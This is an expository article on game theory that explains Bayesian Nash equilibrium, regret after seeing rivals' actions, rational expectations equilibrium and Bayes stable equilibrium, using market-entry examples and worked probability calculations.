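# Stable Outcomes in Games with Private Information: Equilibrium When Players See Each Other's Actions and Do Not Deviate

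## Games with private information and why equilibrium play can end in regret

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An airline deciding whether to fly a route cares whether a competitor will fly it too, and a country setting tariffs cares about its neighbours' tariffs. Often the participants know different things. The airline knows its own costs and demand forecast but can only guess at its competitor's. Economists call this a game with private information, or a game of incomplete information. Since the late 1960s their usual solution for such games has been the Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE), in which each participant does as well as it can on average, given what it privately knows and how the others behave.

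Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) describes choices that players make before they see what the others did. Once they see the others' actions, some players may wish they had acted differently. This regret doesn't affect the outcome if choices are final, but players who can still change their actions will do so, and the equilibrium no longer describes the outcome. Because firms and countries often settle into choices that everyone can see and nobody changes, some economists have looked for solutions in which no player has this regret. Understanding their proposals requires knowing the standard theory and seeing a case in which it fails.

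### What the players know and what they are playing for

The standard theory comes from John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained that earlier theorists had made little progress because players' beliefs about each other form an endless chain. When two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs, firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. Firm 2's price depends on what it believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 also needs a belief about that belief. Firm 2 has beliefs about firm 1's beliefs too, and firm 1 must form beliefs about those in turn.

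Harsanyi replaced the regress of beliefs about beliefs with a lottery. Before play begins, chance (which game theorists call "nature") draws the facts that the players are unsure of: each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm finds out about the other. Each firm then learns part of the result. Both know the odds, so each can use ordinary probability to work out what to believe about the other, what the other probably believes about it, and so on to any level. Harsanyi called these odds the "basic probability distribution"; they are now usually called the *common prior*. The common prior is a substantive assumption, since people can disagree about the odds, and Harsanyi devoted part of the work to players whose beliefs fit no shared distribution.

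The lottery converts a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, which game theorists already had tools to analyze. According to the open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a game has incomplete information when at least one player does not quite know which game she is in. After the conversion, every player knows the game, but some have not seen nature's move.

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, write such a game in two parts. The *basic game* lists

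- the players, and the actions open to each;
- the possible *states*, a state $\omega$ being the facts that determine payoffs;
- the common prior $\psi(\omega)$, which gives the probability of each state;
- each player's payoff $u_i(a,\omega)$, which depends on the state and on the *outcome* $a$, the list of actions taken, one for each player.

A *signal* $t_i$ is what player $i$ privately learns about the state. The *information structure* gives the probability $\pi(t\mid\omega)$ that the players receive the list of signals $t$ when the state is $\omega$. Signals can be exact, vague or uninformative, and they can be correlated across players.

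The split is useful because outsiders can hope to learn much more about one part than the other. An economist can find out something about the profits of a restaurant site, but what the manager knew about the site before signing the lease is much harder to recover. Bergemann and Morris (2013) made this point in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, where they introduced Bayes correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution concept that covers every information structure at once. They argued that information is in the players' minds and may leave no observable trace, while outcomes can be very sensitive to it.

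A player who receives a signal revises the prior by Bayes' rule. The probability of a state, given the signal, is the prior probability of that state times the chance of getting the signal in it, divided by the overall chance of getting the signal:

$$\Pr(\omega\mid t_i)=\frac{\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t_i\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\psi(\omega')\,\pi(t_i\mid\omega')}.$$

Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, gives a simple case. A market is good or bad with equal chance, and a firm's research gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a favourable report, the firm should put the chance of a good market at 0.8, or at 0.6 if the research is right only 60% of the time. The prior matters too. If only one market in five were good, a favourable report from the 80% research would raise the chance to only 0.5.

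Whether the firm then acts on its signal depends on the payoffs. In an example from *Information Design*, investing loses 1 in a bad market and earns 0.55 in a good one, and the two are equally likely. With no signal, the firm does not invest, since it would lose 0.225 on average. A favourable signal that is right 60% of the time cuts the expected loss to 0.07, so the firm still does not invest. If the signal is right 70% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.085 and the firm invests.

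### Nash equilibrium and its Bayesian version

When nobody has private information, a *pure Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. "Pure" means that nobody randomises. Some games have no such outcome. In matching pennies, each player shows a coin, and one player wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by turning their coin over. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

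In a pure Nash equilibrium, no player wants to change their action alone after seeing the outcome, because each is already playing a best response to what the others actually do.

Private information breaks that link. A player cannot respond to the others' actions when those actions depend on signals that the player has not seen. So the object of choice becomes a *strategy* $s_i$, a plan that fixes an action for every signal the player might receive. A list of strategies is a BNE if, for every player $i$, every signal $t_i$ that the player might get and every alternative action $a_i'$,

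$$\sum_{\omega,\,t_{-i}}\Pr(\omega,t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\big[u_i(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),\omega)-u_i(a_i',s_{-i}(t_{-i}),\omega)\big]\;\ge\;0,$$

where the subscript $-i$ stands for everybody except $i$. The same condition defines an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with Harsanyi's lottery in it. What matters for regret is the sum over $t_{-i}$. Before play, the player averages over all the things that the others might have learned and might therefore do. After play, if actions are visible, the player faces one particular list of actions, and the plan that was best on average need not be best against that list.

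### The entry game

Economists who study competition have a favourite small game for these questions. Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. A firm that enters earns $e_i$ if it is alone and $e_i+k$ if the rival is there too. Write $a_i=1$ for entering and $a_i=0$ for staying out, and firm $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i = a_i\,(e_i + k\,a_j).$$

The *shock* $e_i$ includes everything that makes the market good or bad for firm $i$, such as local tastes, its costs or the quality of its managers. The number $k$ is the effect of the rival's presence. It is negative for competing shops but can be positive where firms gain by doing the same thing, as in Jeong's example of radio stations choosing when to air commercials. The state is the pair $(e_1,e_2)$. Each firm's payoff depends on the state only through its own shock, a case economists call *private values*.

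The basic game is now complete except for the odds of the shocks. The information structure is still open. Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, works with four, which run here from the most informative to the least:

| Information structure | Firm 1 learns | Firm 2 learns |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | both shocks | both shocks |
| Private | its own shock | its own shock |
| One-informed | its own shock | nothing |
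| Null | nothing | nothing |

Most empirical studies of entry assume either complete or private information. Jeong places the classic papers of Bresnahan and Reiss, of Tamer, and of Ciliberto and Tamer in the first group, and those of Seim, of Aradillas-Lopez, and of Bajari and colleagues in the second. In both groups, a firm knows exactly how profitable it would be, apart from what its rival does. Jeong doubts this and lets firms buy more or less precise information about their own profits. Applied to US airline routes, the model implies that low-cost carriers buy less precise information than other airlines. This inference from entry patterns depends on a particular formula for the cost of information, so it is suggestive at most, but it makes it plausible that some firms enter with only partial knowledge of their own profits. The one-informed structure suits an industry where one firm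 leads in market research and its rival does little.

### Two firms, two possible shocks

For example, let $k=-1$, and let each firm's shock be 0.6 or −0.5 with equal probability, independently of the other's. Each firm sees its own shock but knows only the probabilities for the other's.

A firm with the shock −0.5 stays out, because entering would lose it 0.5 if it is alone and 1.5 if its rival also enters. Each firm can work this out about the other, so it knows that its rival enters with probability at most 1/2. A firm with the shock 0.6 therefore expects at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 from entering, which is better than staying out. Both preferences are strict, so neither type of firm randomises, and the game has exactly one BNE: a firm enters when its shock is 0.6 and stays out when it is −0.5.

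| Shocks $(e_1,e_2)$ | Probability | BNE outcome | Profits | Pure Nash outcomes if both knew both shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 1/4 | both enter | −0.4, −0.4 | only firm 1 enters, or only firm 2 enters |
| 0.6, −0.5 | 1/4 | only firm 1 enters | 0.6, 0 | only firm 1 enters |
| −0.5, 0.6 | 1/4 | only firm 2 enters | 0, 0.6 | only firm 2 enters |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 1/4 | neither enters | 0, 0 | neither enters |

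With probability 1/4 both firms enter and each loses 0.4. Both were right to enter, because a firm with a shock of 0.6 had an equal chance of gaining 0.6 or losing 0.4, for an average gain of 0.1. But each now sees that the other has entered, and would earn 0 by leaving. Each firm has *regret after play*, meaning that after seeing the other players' actions, it wishes it had acted differently. The term refers to an incentive, so it applies whether or not the firm's managers feel regret.

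With everything else unchanged, the result holds for any good shock $h$ between 0 and 1, not just 0.6. If $h$ is above 1/2, the same argument applies. If $h$ is below 1/2, a firm with a good shock no longer wants to enter against a rival that always enters on a good shock. In one BNE of that game, firm 1 enters on a good shock and firm 2 never enters. With probability 1/4, firm 2 has a good shock, sees an empty market and regrets staying out. The other equilibria also leave regret with some probability. The problem goes away only when $h$ reaches 1, because the market can then carry both firms.

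The information structure matters more. With complete information and the original numbers, two firms that both have the shock 0.6 can settle on one entering and the other staying out, and neither wants to change. They could also randomise, each entering with probability 0.6. Both then enter 36% of the time and neither enters 16% of the time, so firms can regret their choices even without private information. Koh notes that empirical economists have long known that both private information and randomisation can cause regret.

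In the one-informed structure, firm 2 knows only that its shock is 0.05 on average. In one BNE, firm 1 enters when its shock is 0.6 and firm 2 stays out, because firm 2 would expect to lose 0.45 by entering against a rival that enters half the time. When firm 1 also stays out, which happens half the time, firm 2 sees that it would have expected to earn 0.05 by entering, and it regrets staying out. Firm 1 never has regrets here because it knows everything firm 2 knows and can foresee what firm 2 will do. This is an instance of a more general result by Mathevet and Taneva that Koh reports. The same game has a second BNE, in which firm 2 always enters, firm 1 always stays out, and neither has regrets. So players may or may not want to change their actions after seeing the outcome of a BNE, and the definition of BNE doesn't distinguish the two cases.

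The null structure also has an equilibrium without regret. One firm enters and expects to earn 0.05, while the other stays out because it would expect to lose 0.95 by entering. The entrant may later find from its accounts that its shock was −0.5 and close down. This does not count as regret after play, which concerns only what a player learns from the others' actions, because the accounts are a new signal.

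With independent shocks, a firm that sees its rival's action learns only what the rival did. If shocks are positively correlated and the firm is unsure of its own, the rival's presence is also evidence about the market, which gives the firm another reason to reconsider.

### When everyone can see and anyone can move

Regret has consequences if players can see each other's actions and revise their own. In the two-type entry game, the two firms then cannot both stay in the market. If one leaves, the other earns 0.6 and stays. If both leave at once, each wants to come back. BNE does not predict which happens, because it models play only up to the moment of entry.

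Many of the choices that economists study look settled in this way. Koh's examples are exporters that sell to the same countries for years, airlines that keep their routes, and restaurants that know exactly who is operating nearby. Koh gives figures for restaurants in urban census tracts in the contiguous United States between 1997 and 2019. A tract with a McDonald's still had one three years later 95% of the time, and the rate for Burger King was 92%. Of the tracts with both, 88% still had both. Two chains that each lost money only because the other was there would be unlikely to stay in the same tract for so long.

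An economist who applies BNE to settled markets can draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose she surveys many two-type markets some years after entry, when one firm has left each loss-making pair and each firm was equally likely to be the one that stayed. She finds no firms in a quarter of the markets, each firm alone in three-eighths, and both firms together in none. Under BNE with private information and independent shocks, each firm's entry depends only on its own shock, so the two firms' entries are independent. If each firm is present in three-eighths of the markets, both should be present in about one in seven. To reconcile BNE with the data, she might suppose that markets that are good for one firm tend to be bad for the other, when the pattern actually arose because firms revised their entry decisions.

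A firm that regrets entering a market may still stay because leaving is too expensive. Koh assumes that the cost of changing course is small next to long-run profit, and simple arithmetic supports this for settled choices. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm that expects to lose 0.4 every year indefinitely would pay up to 8 to leave, twenty times the annual loss. His direct evidence on fast food is weaker. McDonald's disclosure to would-be franchisees for 2021 puts average yearly sales at about $3.5 million for a traditional US restaurant, and the cost of signs, seating, equipment and decor at $1 million to $1.6 million, some of which an owner can resell or use elsewhere. But sales are not profit, and the company does not report profit per restaurant, so the comparison makes the assumption look stronger than it is. Koh also cites estimates by Aguirregabiria and Magesan for the same two chains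 in Britain from 1991 to 1995, in which the unrecoverable cost of entry is small relative to annual variable profits. They could not estimate the cost of leaving because neither chain closed any outlets in those years. The assumption seems reasonable for burger outlets but would need much more support for a steelworks or a mine.

### Where Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the right description

BNE is adequate for the situations it was built for, in which players cannot revise their choices after seeing each other's actions. Jeong's model of entry has a typical timeline: nature draws the shocks, the firms gather information and receive their signals, they choose at the same time, and they earn profits. No firm can reconsider after seeing its rival's choice. Similarly, a sealed bid in an auction is binding, so a winner who learns that the next bid was far lower may regret bidding so much but cannot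 bid again. Firms that sign long leases in the same month are in much the same position until the leases end. In a new industry, BNE could describe the first wave of entry well but the market ten years later poorly.

BNE can also describe play that goes on for years, provided that the players never see what the others are doing. Secret research spending might qualify. But the players must also be unable to infer each other's actions from their own payoffs. In the two-type entry game, a firm that could not see its rival but could read its own accounts would find a loss of 0.4 instead of the profit of 0.6 it had hoped for, and would know that its rival had also entered.

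## Stable outcomes and beliefs that take account of what others did

When players can see each other's actions and change their own, an outcome lasts only if nobody wants to leave it. Whether a player wants to leave depends on what the player believes about the state, so a definition of stability has to include beliefs. Let $\mu_i(\omega)$ be the probability that player $i$ gives to state $\omega$ after seeing what everybody did. Koh calls an outcome $a$ *stable* with respect to these beliefs if, for every player $i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

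$$\sum_{\omega}\mu_i(\omega)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

In other words, no player expects to gain by changing their action while the others keep theirs. Unlike in BNE, each player has already seen the others' actions $a_{-i}$ and is uncertain only about the state. Koh also assumes that the state changes slowly enough to treat it as fixed.

The inequality puts no limits on the beliefs. If a firm is convinced, for no good reason, that a market is unprofitable, it will stay out forever, and the outcome will count as stable given that belief. The hard part of giving a useful definition is specifying which beliefs are reasonable.

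### A leader that knows the market

Take the entry game again, with $k=-1$, but let both firms have the same shock, which is +2 if the market is good and −2 if it is bad, with equal probability. Only firm 1 observes the shock, as in the one-informed structure. A firm's profits are then as follows.

| | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| Enters alone | 2 | −2 |
| Enters with its rival | 1 | −3 |
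| Stays out | 0 | 0 |

Firm 1 enters a good market and avoids a bad one, whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 can work this out. If it enters, half the time the market is good and it earns 1, sharing the market with firm 1. The other half of the time it is alone in a bad market and loses 2. Its expected payoff from entering is −0.5, so it stays out, and this is the only BNE.

Now suppose the market is good, so that firm 1 is in and firm 2 is out. If firm 2 puts the chance of a good market at $q$, it expects to earn $q-3(1-q)=4q-3$ by joining firm 1, so the outcome is stable with respect to any belief with $q$ no higher than 3/4. This includes the prior of 1/2, at which firm 2 would expect to lose 1 by entering. But firm 1 enters only good markets, so once firm 2 sees firm 1 in the market, it should set $q$ to 1, and it would then gain 1 by entering.

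So each player's action must be the best one available given their beliefs, and those beliefs must include whatever the other players' actions reveal. Koh calls this requirement consistency.

In Koh's example, a coffee chain's own research finds a neighbourhood unattractive, but the chain then sees Starbucks open there. Suppose that good and bad neighbourhoods are equally common, that the chain's research is right 80% of the time and Starbucks's 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that Starbucks opens only when its research is favourable. Based on its own research, the chain puts the chance that the neighbourhood is good at 0.2. After seeing Starbucks open, it should raise this to about 0.69. Tom O'Keefe, the founder of the Seattle chain Tully's, went further and said his early strategy was to "open across the street from every Starbucks" because Starbucks was so good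 at finding locations.

In that example the information flows one way. If Starbucks also watches the other chain, it can learn from the chain's response. If the chain stays away even though Starbucks is there, it probably had a bad report, which is bad news for Starbucks. The inferences are circular, because what Starbucks can infer from the chain's presence depends on when the chain enters, which depends on what the chain infers from Starbucks's behaviour. Liu (2020), in *Stability and Bayesian Consistency in Two-Sided Markets*, found the same circularity in the theory of matching workers with firms. The absence of deviations is also information, and Liu thought it futile to derive the final beliefs by updating the prior step by step from a sequence of deviations that did not happen.

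### What traders learn from prices

The solution came from the theory of asset markets. Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, studied traders with different information about what they are trading. Prices depend on what the traders know, so a trader can learn from prices what others knew at the start. This requires a model of how prices are related to the traders' information, but that relationship depends on how traders use the model. Radner's equilibrium is a relationship between prices and information that still holds when the traders know it and act on it.

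For example, suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50. Some traders know which, and the others would pay up to 75. The informed traders buy if the share is worth 100 and sell if it is worth 50, and the price might settle at 85 or 65 respectively. But the other traders can learn this pattern. A trader who sees a price of 85 then knows that the share is worth 100 and wants to buy, so that price cannot last. If the price instead equals the share's value, everybody can infer the value from the price and nobody wants to trade further.

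Radner studied a particular model of asset trading with finitely many possible states of the traders' initial information. He proved that *generically*, meaning in all but exceptional versions of the model, there are equilibria in which prices reveal all of that information to everyone. The intuition is that prices can vary continuously, so two different states of information lead to exactly the same price only by coincidence.

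The name "rational expectations" causes some confusion. *Hayek, Radner and Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2018) points out that Radner's meaning is very different from the usual one in macroeconomics. Macroeconomists usually mean that people's forecasts agree with the predictions of the economist's own model, while Radner's equilibrium is about learning what other people know.

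### Replacing the price with the outcome

Players in a game can learn from each other's actions in the same way that traders learn from prices. Minelli and Polemarchakis (2001), in *Information at equilibrium*, observed that in Harsanyi's theory players learn nothing from what others do in the same round, because the theory takes simultaneous moves literally. They considered this naive.

Koh's version replaces Radner's price function with an *outcome function* $\delta(a\mid t)$, which gives the probability of each outcome $a$ given the list $t$ of the players' signals. The game then proceeds as follows.

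1. Nature draws a state $\omega$, and the players receive their private signals $t$.
2. The outcome function produces an outcome $a$.
3. All the players see the whole outcome.
4. Each player knows $\delta$ and uses Bayes' rule to work out what the outcome implies about the state.
5. Each player decides whether to keep to their action or switch.

In step 4, a player with the signal $t_i$ who sees the outcome $a$ arrives at the belief

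$$\Pr(\omega\mid t_i,a)=\frac{\sum_{t_{-i}}\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i}\mid\omega)\,\delta(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})}{\sum_{\omega',\,t_{-i}}\psi(\omega')\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i}\mid\omega')\,\delta(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})}.$$

This is the ordinary updating rule with one extra factor. The player knows their own signal but not the others', so the rule weights each possible list of the others' signals by how likely it was to lead to the outcome the player sees.

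The outcome function is a *rational expectations equilibrium* (REE) if nobody ever switches in step 5. That is, for every player $i$, every signal $t_i$ and every outcome $a$ that can occur together, and every alternative action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{\omega}\Pr(\omega\mid t_i,a)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

This is the stability inequality with the free belief $\mu_i$ replaced by the one that Bayes' rule gives, so the outcomes must be stable under the beliefs they determine.

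The condition also breaks the circle of inference, because it applies to every signal a player might hold when a given outcome occurs. The player would not deviate with any of those signals, so nobody learns anything more from seeing the player not deviate. As long as the state and the signals stay the same, the outcome can persist without anyone revising their beliefs further.

An outcome function may depend on the players' signals but not directly on the state. For example, if no firm has information about next year's demand, entry this year cannot depend on that demand.

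### The leader and the follower

Under these conditions, the informed-leader game has only one REE, with both firms in good markets and neither in bad ones. Firm 1 gains by being in a good market whether or not firm 2 is there, and loses by being in a bad one, so in any REE it is in exactly when the market is good. Firm 2 can therefore tell the state of the market from firm 1's presence. It must be in when the market is good, because it earns 1 there, and out when the market is bad, because it would lose 2 by being there alone.

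Before anyone learns whether the market is good, each firm expects to earn 0.5 in this equilibrium. In the BNE, firm 1 expects 1 and firm 2 expects 0. The total is the same, but half of firm 1's BNE profit goes to firm 2 because firm 1 cannot use its knowledge without revealing it. *Self-Fulfilling Mechanisms and Rational Expectations* (Forges and Minelli, 1994) uses a closely related condition and gives examples in which the payoffs it allows do not overlap with those of Nash equilibria. The informed-leader game is another example.

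Actions usually reveal less than this. Two firms that can each enter or stay out have only four possible outcomes, whereas a price can take any value. If firm 1 could receive several grades of good news and entered after all of them, firm 2 would learn only that the news was good enough for firm 1 to enter.

### Why separate strategies are not enough

In the two-type entry game, each firm sees only its own shock, which is 0.6 or −0.5. In any REE, a firm with the shock −0.5 must be out. A firm with the shock 0.6 must be in if its rival is out, since it earns 0.6, and out if its rival is in, since it would lose 0.4.

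| Shocks $(e_1,e_2)$ | BNE outcome | REE outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | both enter | only firm 1 with probability $p$, only firm 2 with probability $1-p$ |
| 0.6, −0.5 | only firm 1 enters | only firm 1 enters |
| −0.5, 0.6 | only firm 2 enters | only firm 2 enters |
| −0.5, −0.5 | neither enters | neither enters |

Any $p$ from 0 to 1 works. With $p=1/2$, these are the frequencies that the economist who surveyed settled markets found hard to reconcile with BNE.

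No pair of strategies in the usual sense can produce this pattern. A strategy for firm 1 gives its probability of entering for each value of its own shock. When firm 1 has the shock 0.6 and firm 2 has −0.5, firm 1 has to be in for certain, so it must enter with probability 1 whenever its own shock is 0.6. The same argument applies to firm 2. But then both firms enter when both shocks are 0.6, which must not happen. Letting the firms toss a coin that both can see doesn't help, because the argument holds separately for heads and for tails.

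Firm 1's action has to depend on firm 2's shock, which firm 1 never observes. This is possible only because the outcome describes the firms' actions after they have seen each other's. Firm 2's shock affects firm 2's action, which in turn affects firm 1's.

An outcome function allows for this because it assigns a probability to each list of all players' actions, given the list of all their signals. Koh took the idea from Liu, who used a similar function to link workers' hidden qualities to the firms that employ them. Every list of ordinary strategies also defines an outcome function. For example, the BNE of the two-type game defines one that is not an REE.

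Minelli and Polemarchakis kept strategies but let each one also depend on what the others' actions reveal. This is enough for the case $p=1$, in which firm 1 has priority. Firm 1 enters whenever its shock is 0.6, and firm 2 enters when its shock is 0.6 and firm 1 is absent. If neither firm has priority, each firm's natural plan is "enter if my shock is 0.6 and the other firm is absent". When both shocks are 0.6, two outcomes fit these plans. Unlike the plans, an outcome function specifies which one occurs or how often each does.

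Firms in this game can also learn from what they see. Suppose that $p=1/2$ and that firm 1 has the shock 0.6 and is alone in the market. Firm 2 had a bad shock with probability 1/2, in which case it was certain to be out, and a good shock with probability 1/2, in which case it was out half the time. Firm 1 should now believe that firm 2 has a good shock with probability 1/3. But this doesn't affect firm 1's choice, because its profit depends on its own shock and on whether firm 2 is in the market, and it already knows both.

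### How much the players have to know

The definition assumes that the players know the outcome function, which is a stronger assumption in some games than in others. In the two-type game a firm doesn't need to know it, because its own shock and its rival's visible action determine its choice, which would be the same even if the firm were wrong about $p$. In the informed-leader game firm 2 has to know that firm 1 is well informed and wants to make money, which a firm could plausibly know about an established competitor.

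The coffee chain needs to know much more, because it must know fairly accurately how often Starbucks's research is wrong. If it believed that the research was right only 70% of the time instead of 90%, it would put the chance of a good neighbourhood at about 0.37 instead of 0.69, and might well decide differently. One can object that a firm has no obvious way to learn its rival's error rate when each market settles only once.

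Koh makes no claim about where the outcome function comes from. In the two-type game, $p=1$ fits an industry in which firm 1 always arrives first, and $p=1/2$ fits one in which the order of arrival is random, but many other histories would lead to the same values of $p$. Modelling the process explicitly would mean specifying who can move when, how often each firm can reconsider and what it sees in the meantime, and Koh expects any such model to rest on ad hoc assumptions. Liu (2023), in *Matching with Incomplete Information*, argues more generally that defining a reasonable solution and showing how people might reach it are separate tasks, and that Nash equilibrium does not explain how equilibrium comes about either. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not show that any particular REE is a likely result of actual competition.

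### Rivals who would respond

A player who considers deviating in an REE takes the other players' actions as fixed, as in Nash equilibrium, but this is less natural when everyone can see and react. Suppose both shocks in the two-type game are 0.6, firm 1 is in the market, and firm 2 is out. Firm 2 stays out because it earns 0 now and would lose 0.4 alongside firm 1. But if firm 2 entered and firm 1 then left, firm 2 would have the market to itself and earn 0.6. Firm 1 might instead stay and wait for firm 2 to leave. The outcome would depend on the firms' patience and finances, which are not part of the game.

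Liu's matching theory also leaves out further rounds of moves and countermoves. Liu notes that players who looked that far ahead would find it harder to upset a matching, so more matchings would be stable. In the entry game, looking ahead can instead make outcomes easier to upset, because the prospect of driving out a rival makes entry more tempting.

A well-informed firm may also want to hide what it knows. Minelli and Polemarchakis acknowledge that their equilibrium abstracts from the strategic side of revealing information, as does Koh's. If the shock in a bad market in the informed-leader game is −0.5 instead of −2, the only REE still has both firms in good markets and neither in bad ones, and firm 1 still earns 0.5 on average. But if firm 1 operated in many such markets and entered all of them, good and bad, firm 2 would learn nothing from its presence. Firm 2 would expect to lose 0.25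 by joining it, so it would stay out everywhere. Firm 1 would earn 2 in the good markets and lose 0.5 in the bad ones, for an average of 0.75. The REE condition rules this out because firm 1 could save 0.5 by leaving any one bad market while firm 2 stayed out. A firm that considered all its markets together might prefer to accept the losses.

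## Bayes stable equilibrium: definition, robustness to unknown information, and existence

To find the REE of a game, one has to know exactly what information the players have, because an outcome function can depend only on their signals. Different information can lead to very different REE. In the informed-leader game, where firm 1 knows whether the market is good, both firms are in half the time. If neither firm knows whether the market is good, entry cannot depend on it, so seeing the outcome leaves the chance of a good market at 1/2. A firm with that belief expects to lose 1 if both are in, so they are never both in.

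An economist who studies real firms rarely knows which of these cases, or the many in between, applies. She may be fairly sure of a minimum, for example that each firm knows its own costs, without knowing what else the firms have found out. She can't check every possible information structure, because there are infinitely many. Koh devised *Bayes stable equilibrium* (BSE) for this situation. It gives all the outcomes that could be stable if the players know at least the minimum.

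### A mediator who announces the outcome

BSE replaces the outcome function with a *decision rule* $\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)$, which gives the probability of outcome $a$ given the state $\omega$ and the players' signals $t$. The outcome can therefore depend on facts about the state that no player's signal reveals. Koh explains the idea with an imaginary mediator who knows everything.

The mediator commits to a decision rule and tells the players the rule. Nature then draws the state and the players' signals. The mediator sees all of them, draws an outcome from the rule, and announces it to everyone. As in an REE, each player uses the outcome to update their beliefs about the state and decides whether to deviate. The decision rule is a BSE if no player ever wants to deviate.

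The model does not require such a mediator to exist. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris distinguish two uses of models like this one. In the literal use, somebody, perhaps a government, chooses what to tell the firms. In the metaphorical use, which is Koh's, the mediator helps an analyst describe what could happen under many information structures. The mediator does not strictly need to know the state either. The announcement only has to be able to vary with the state, as a medical test result varies with a condition that the doctor does not yet know.

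### The obedience condition

Suppose that player $i$ has the signal $t_i$ and hears the outcome $a$. The player's belief about the state is the same as in an REE, with $\sigma$ in place of $\delta$:

$$\Pr(\omega\mid t_i,a)=\frac{\sum_{t_{-i}}\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i}\mid\omega)\,\sigma(a\mid\omega,t_i,t_{-i})}{D},$$

where the numerator is the probability that the state is $\omega$, the player gets the signal $t_i$ and the mediator announces $a$. The denominator $D$ is the sum of these numerators over all states, which is the overall probability that the player gets this signal and hears this outcome. The player follows the announcement if the stability inequality holds under this belief for every alternative action $a_i'$.

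Every term in that inequality's sum has the same denominator. $D$ does not vary with $\omega$, because it already adds up all the states. It does not vary with $a_i'$ either, because the player has learned the same thing whichever action they go on to consider. Multiplying the whole inequality by the positive number $D$ therefore leaves its direction unchanged and gives the *obedience condition*:

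$$\sum_{\omega,\,t_{-i}}\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t\mid\omega)\,\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

for every player $i$, signal $t_i$, outcome $a$ and alternative action $a_i'$. If the player never gets the signal $t_i$ together with the outcome $a$, then $D$ is zero and the belief is undefined. But every term in the last sum is then zero as well, so the inequality holds automatically, and there is no need to work out beforehand which combinations can occur.

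The obedience condition is linear in the unknown probabilities $\sigma$ because it multiplies each one by a known number, whereas the original inequality has $\sigma$ in both the numerator and the denominator.

In the investment example from *Information Design*, a firm loses 1 by investing in a bad market and earns 0.55 in a good one, and the two are equally likely. Suppose the mediator's decision rule recommends investing with probability $g$ in a good market and $b$ in a bad one. The firm obeys a recommendation to invest if $\tfrac12(0.55)g-\tfrac12 b\ge 0$, so $b$ can be as high as $0.55g$. The mediator can therefore recommend investing in every good market and in 55% of bad ones. After such a recommendation, the firm puts the chance of a good market at about 0.65 and expects to break even. It invests 77.5% of the time, compared with never under no information and half the time under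 full information.

### When neither firm knows the market

In the informed-leader game, a firm in a good market earns 2 alone and 1 with its rival, and a firm in a bad market loses 2 alone and 3 with its rival. Suppose that neither firm has any signal (the null information structure). Both firms hear the same announcement, so they share a belief. Let $p$ be the probability they then assign to a good market. A firm that is alone in the market expects $2p-2(1-p)=4p-2$, and a firm that is in with its rival expects $p-3(1-p)=4p-3$.

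| Announced outcome | No firm wants to deviate if | Range of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both out | entering alone would not pay | at most 1/2 |
| One in, one out | being in alone pays, and joining would not | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| Both in | being in together pays | at least 3/4 |

The mediator's choice of these beliefs is limited because their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. Bergemann and Morris describe information as splitting a player's belief in this way. Here the average of $p$ must be 1/2. If both firms are in with probability $m$, then $p$ is at least 3/4 with probability $m$, which contributes at least $\tfrac34 m$ to the average. So $m$ is at most 2/3.

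Both firms are in with probability 2/3 if the mediator announces "both in" in every good market and in one bad market out of three, and "both out" in the rest. After "both in", $p$ is exactly 3/4 and each firm expects to earn zero, which is just enough to keep it in. If the mediator instead announces "both out" in every market, $p$ stays at 1/2 and the firms are never in together. The mediator can achieve any probability from 0 to 2/3 by randomizing between these two rules.

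The same reasoning limits the probabilities of all the outcomes jointly. Let $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the probabilities that none, one or both of the firms are in. The lowest beliefs compatible with these outcomes are 0, 1/2 and 3/4, respectively, so the average belief can equal 1/2 only if $\tfrac12 m_1+\tfrac34 m_2\le\tfrac12$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this simplifies to $m_2\le 2m_0$. Markets with both firms can therefore be at most twice as common as empty markets, and every set of frequencies satisfying this limit comes from some BSE.

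Neither firm knows whether the market is good, yet both are more likely to be in it when it is good. Real markets have no mediator to tell them, so the information must reach the firms some other way.

### Extra signals in place of the mediator

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, studied which outcomes can arise in BNE when players observe the signals the analyst knows about and possibly others. Koh uses their definition of an *expansion*. An information structure $S^*$ is an expansion of $S$ if each player still receives their original signal $t_i$ and may also receive an extra one, $\tilde t_i$. The extra signals occur with probability $\lambda(\tilde t\mid\omega,t)$, so they can depend on the state and on all players' original signals, and they can be correlated across players.

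In the entry game, the private structure is an expansion of the one-informed structure because firm 2 also learns its own shock. The complete structure is an expansion of the private one. Every structure is an expansion of the null structure, so taking the null structure as the minimum means assuming nothing about what the players know. Some structures cannot be ranked against each other, such as one in which only firm 1 knows its shock and one in which only firm 2 does.

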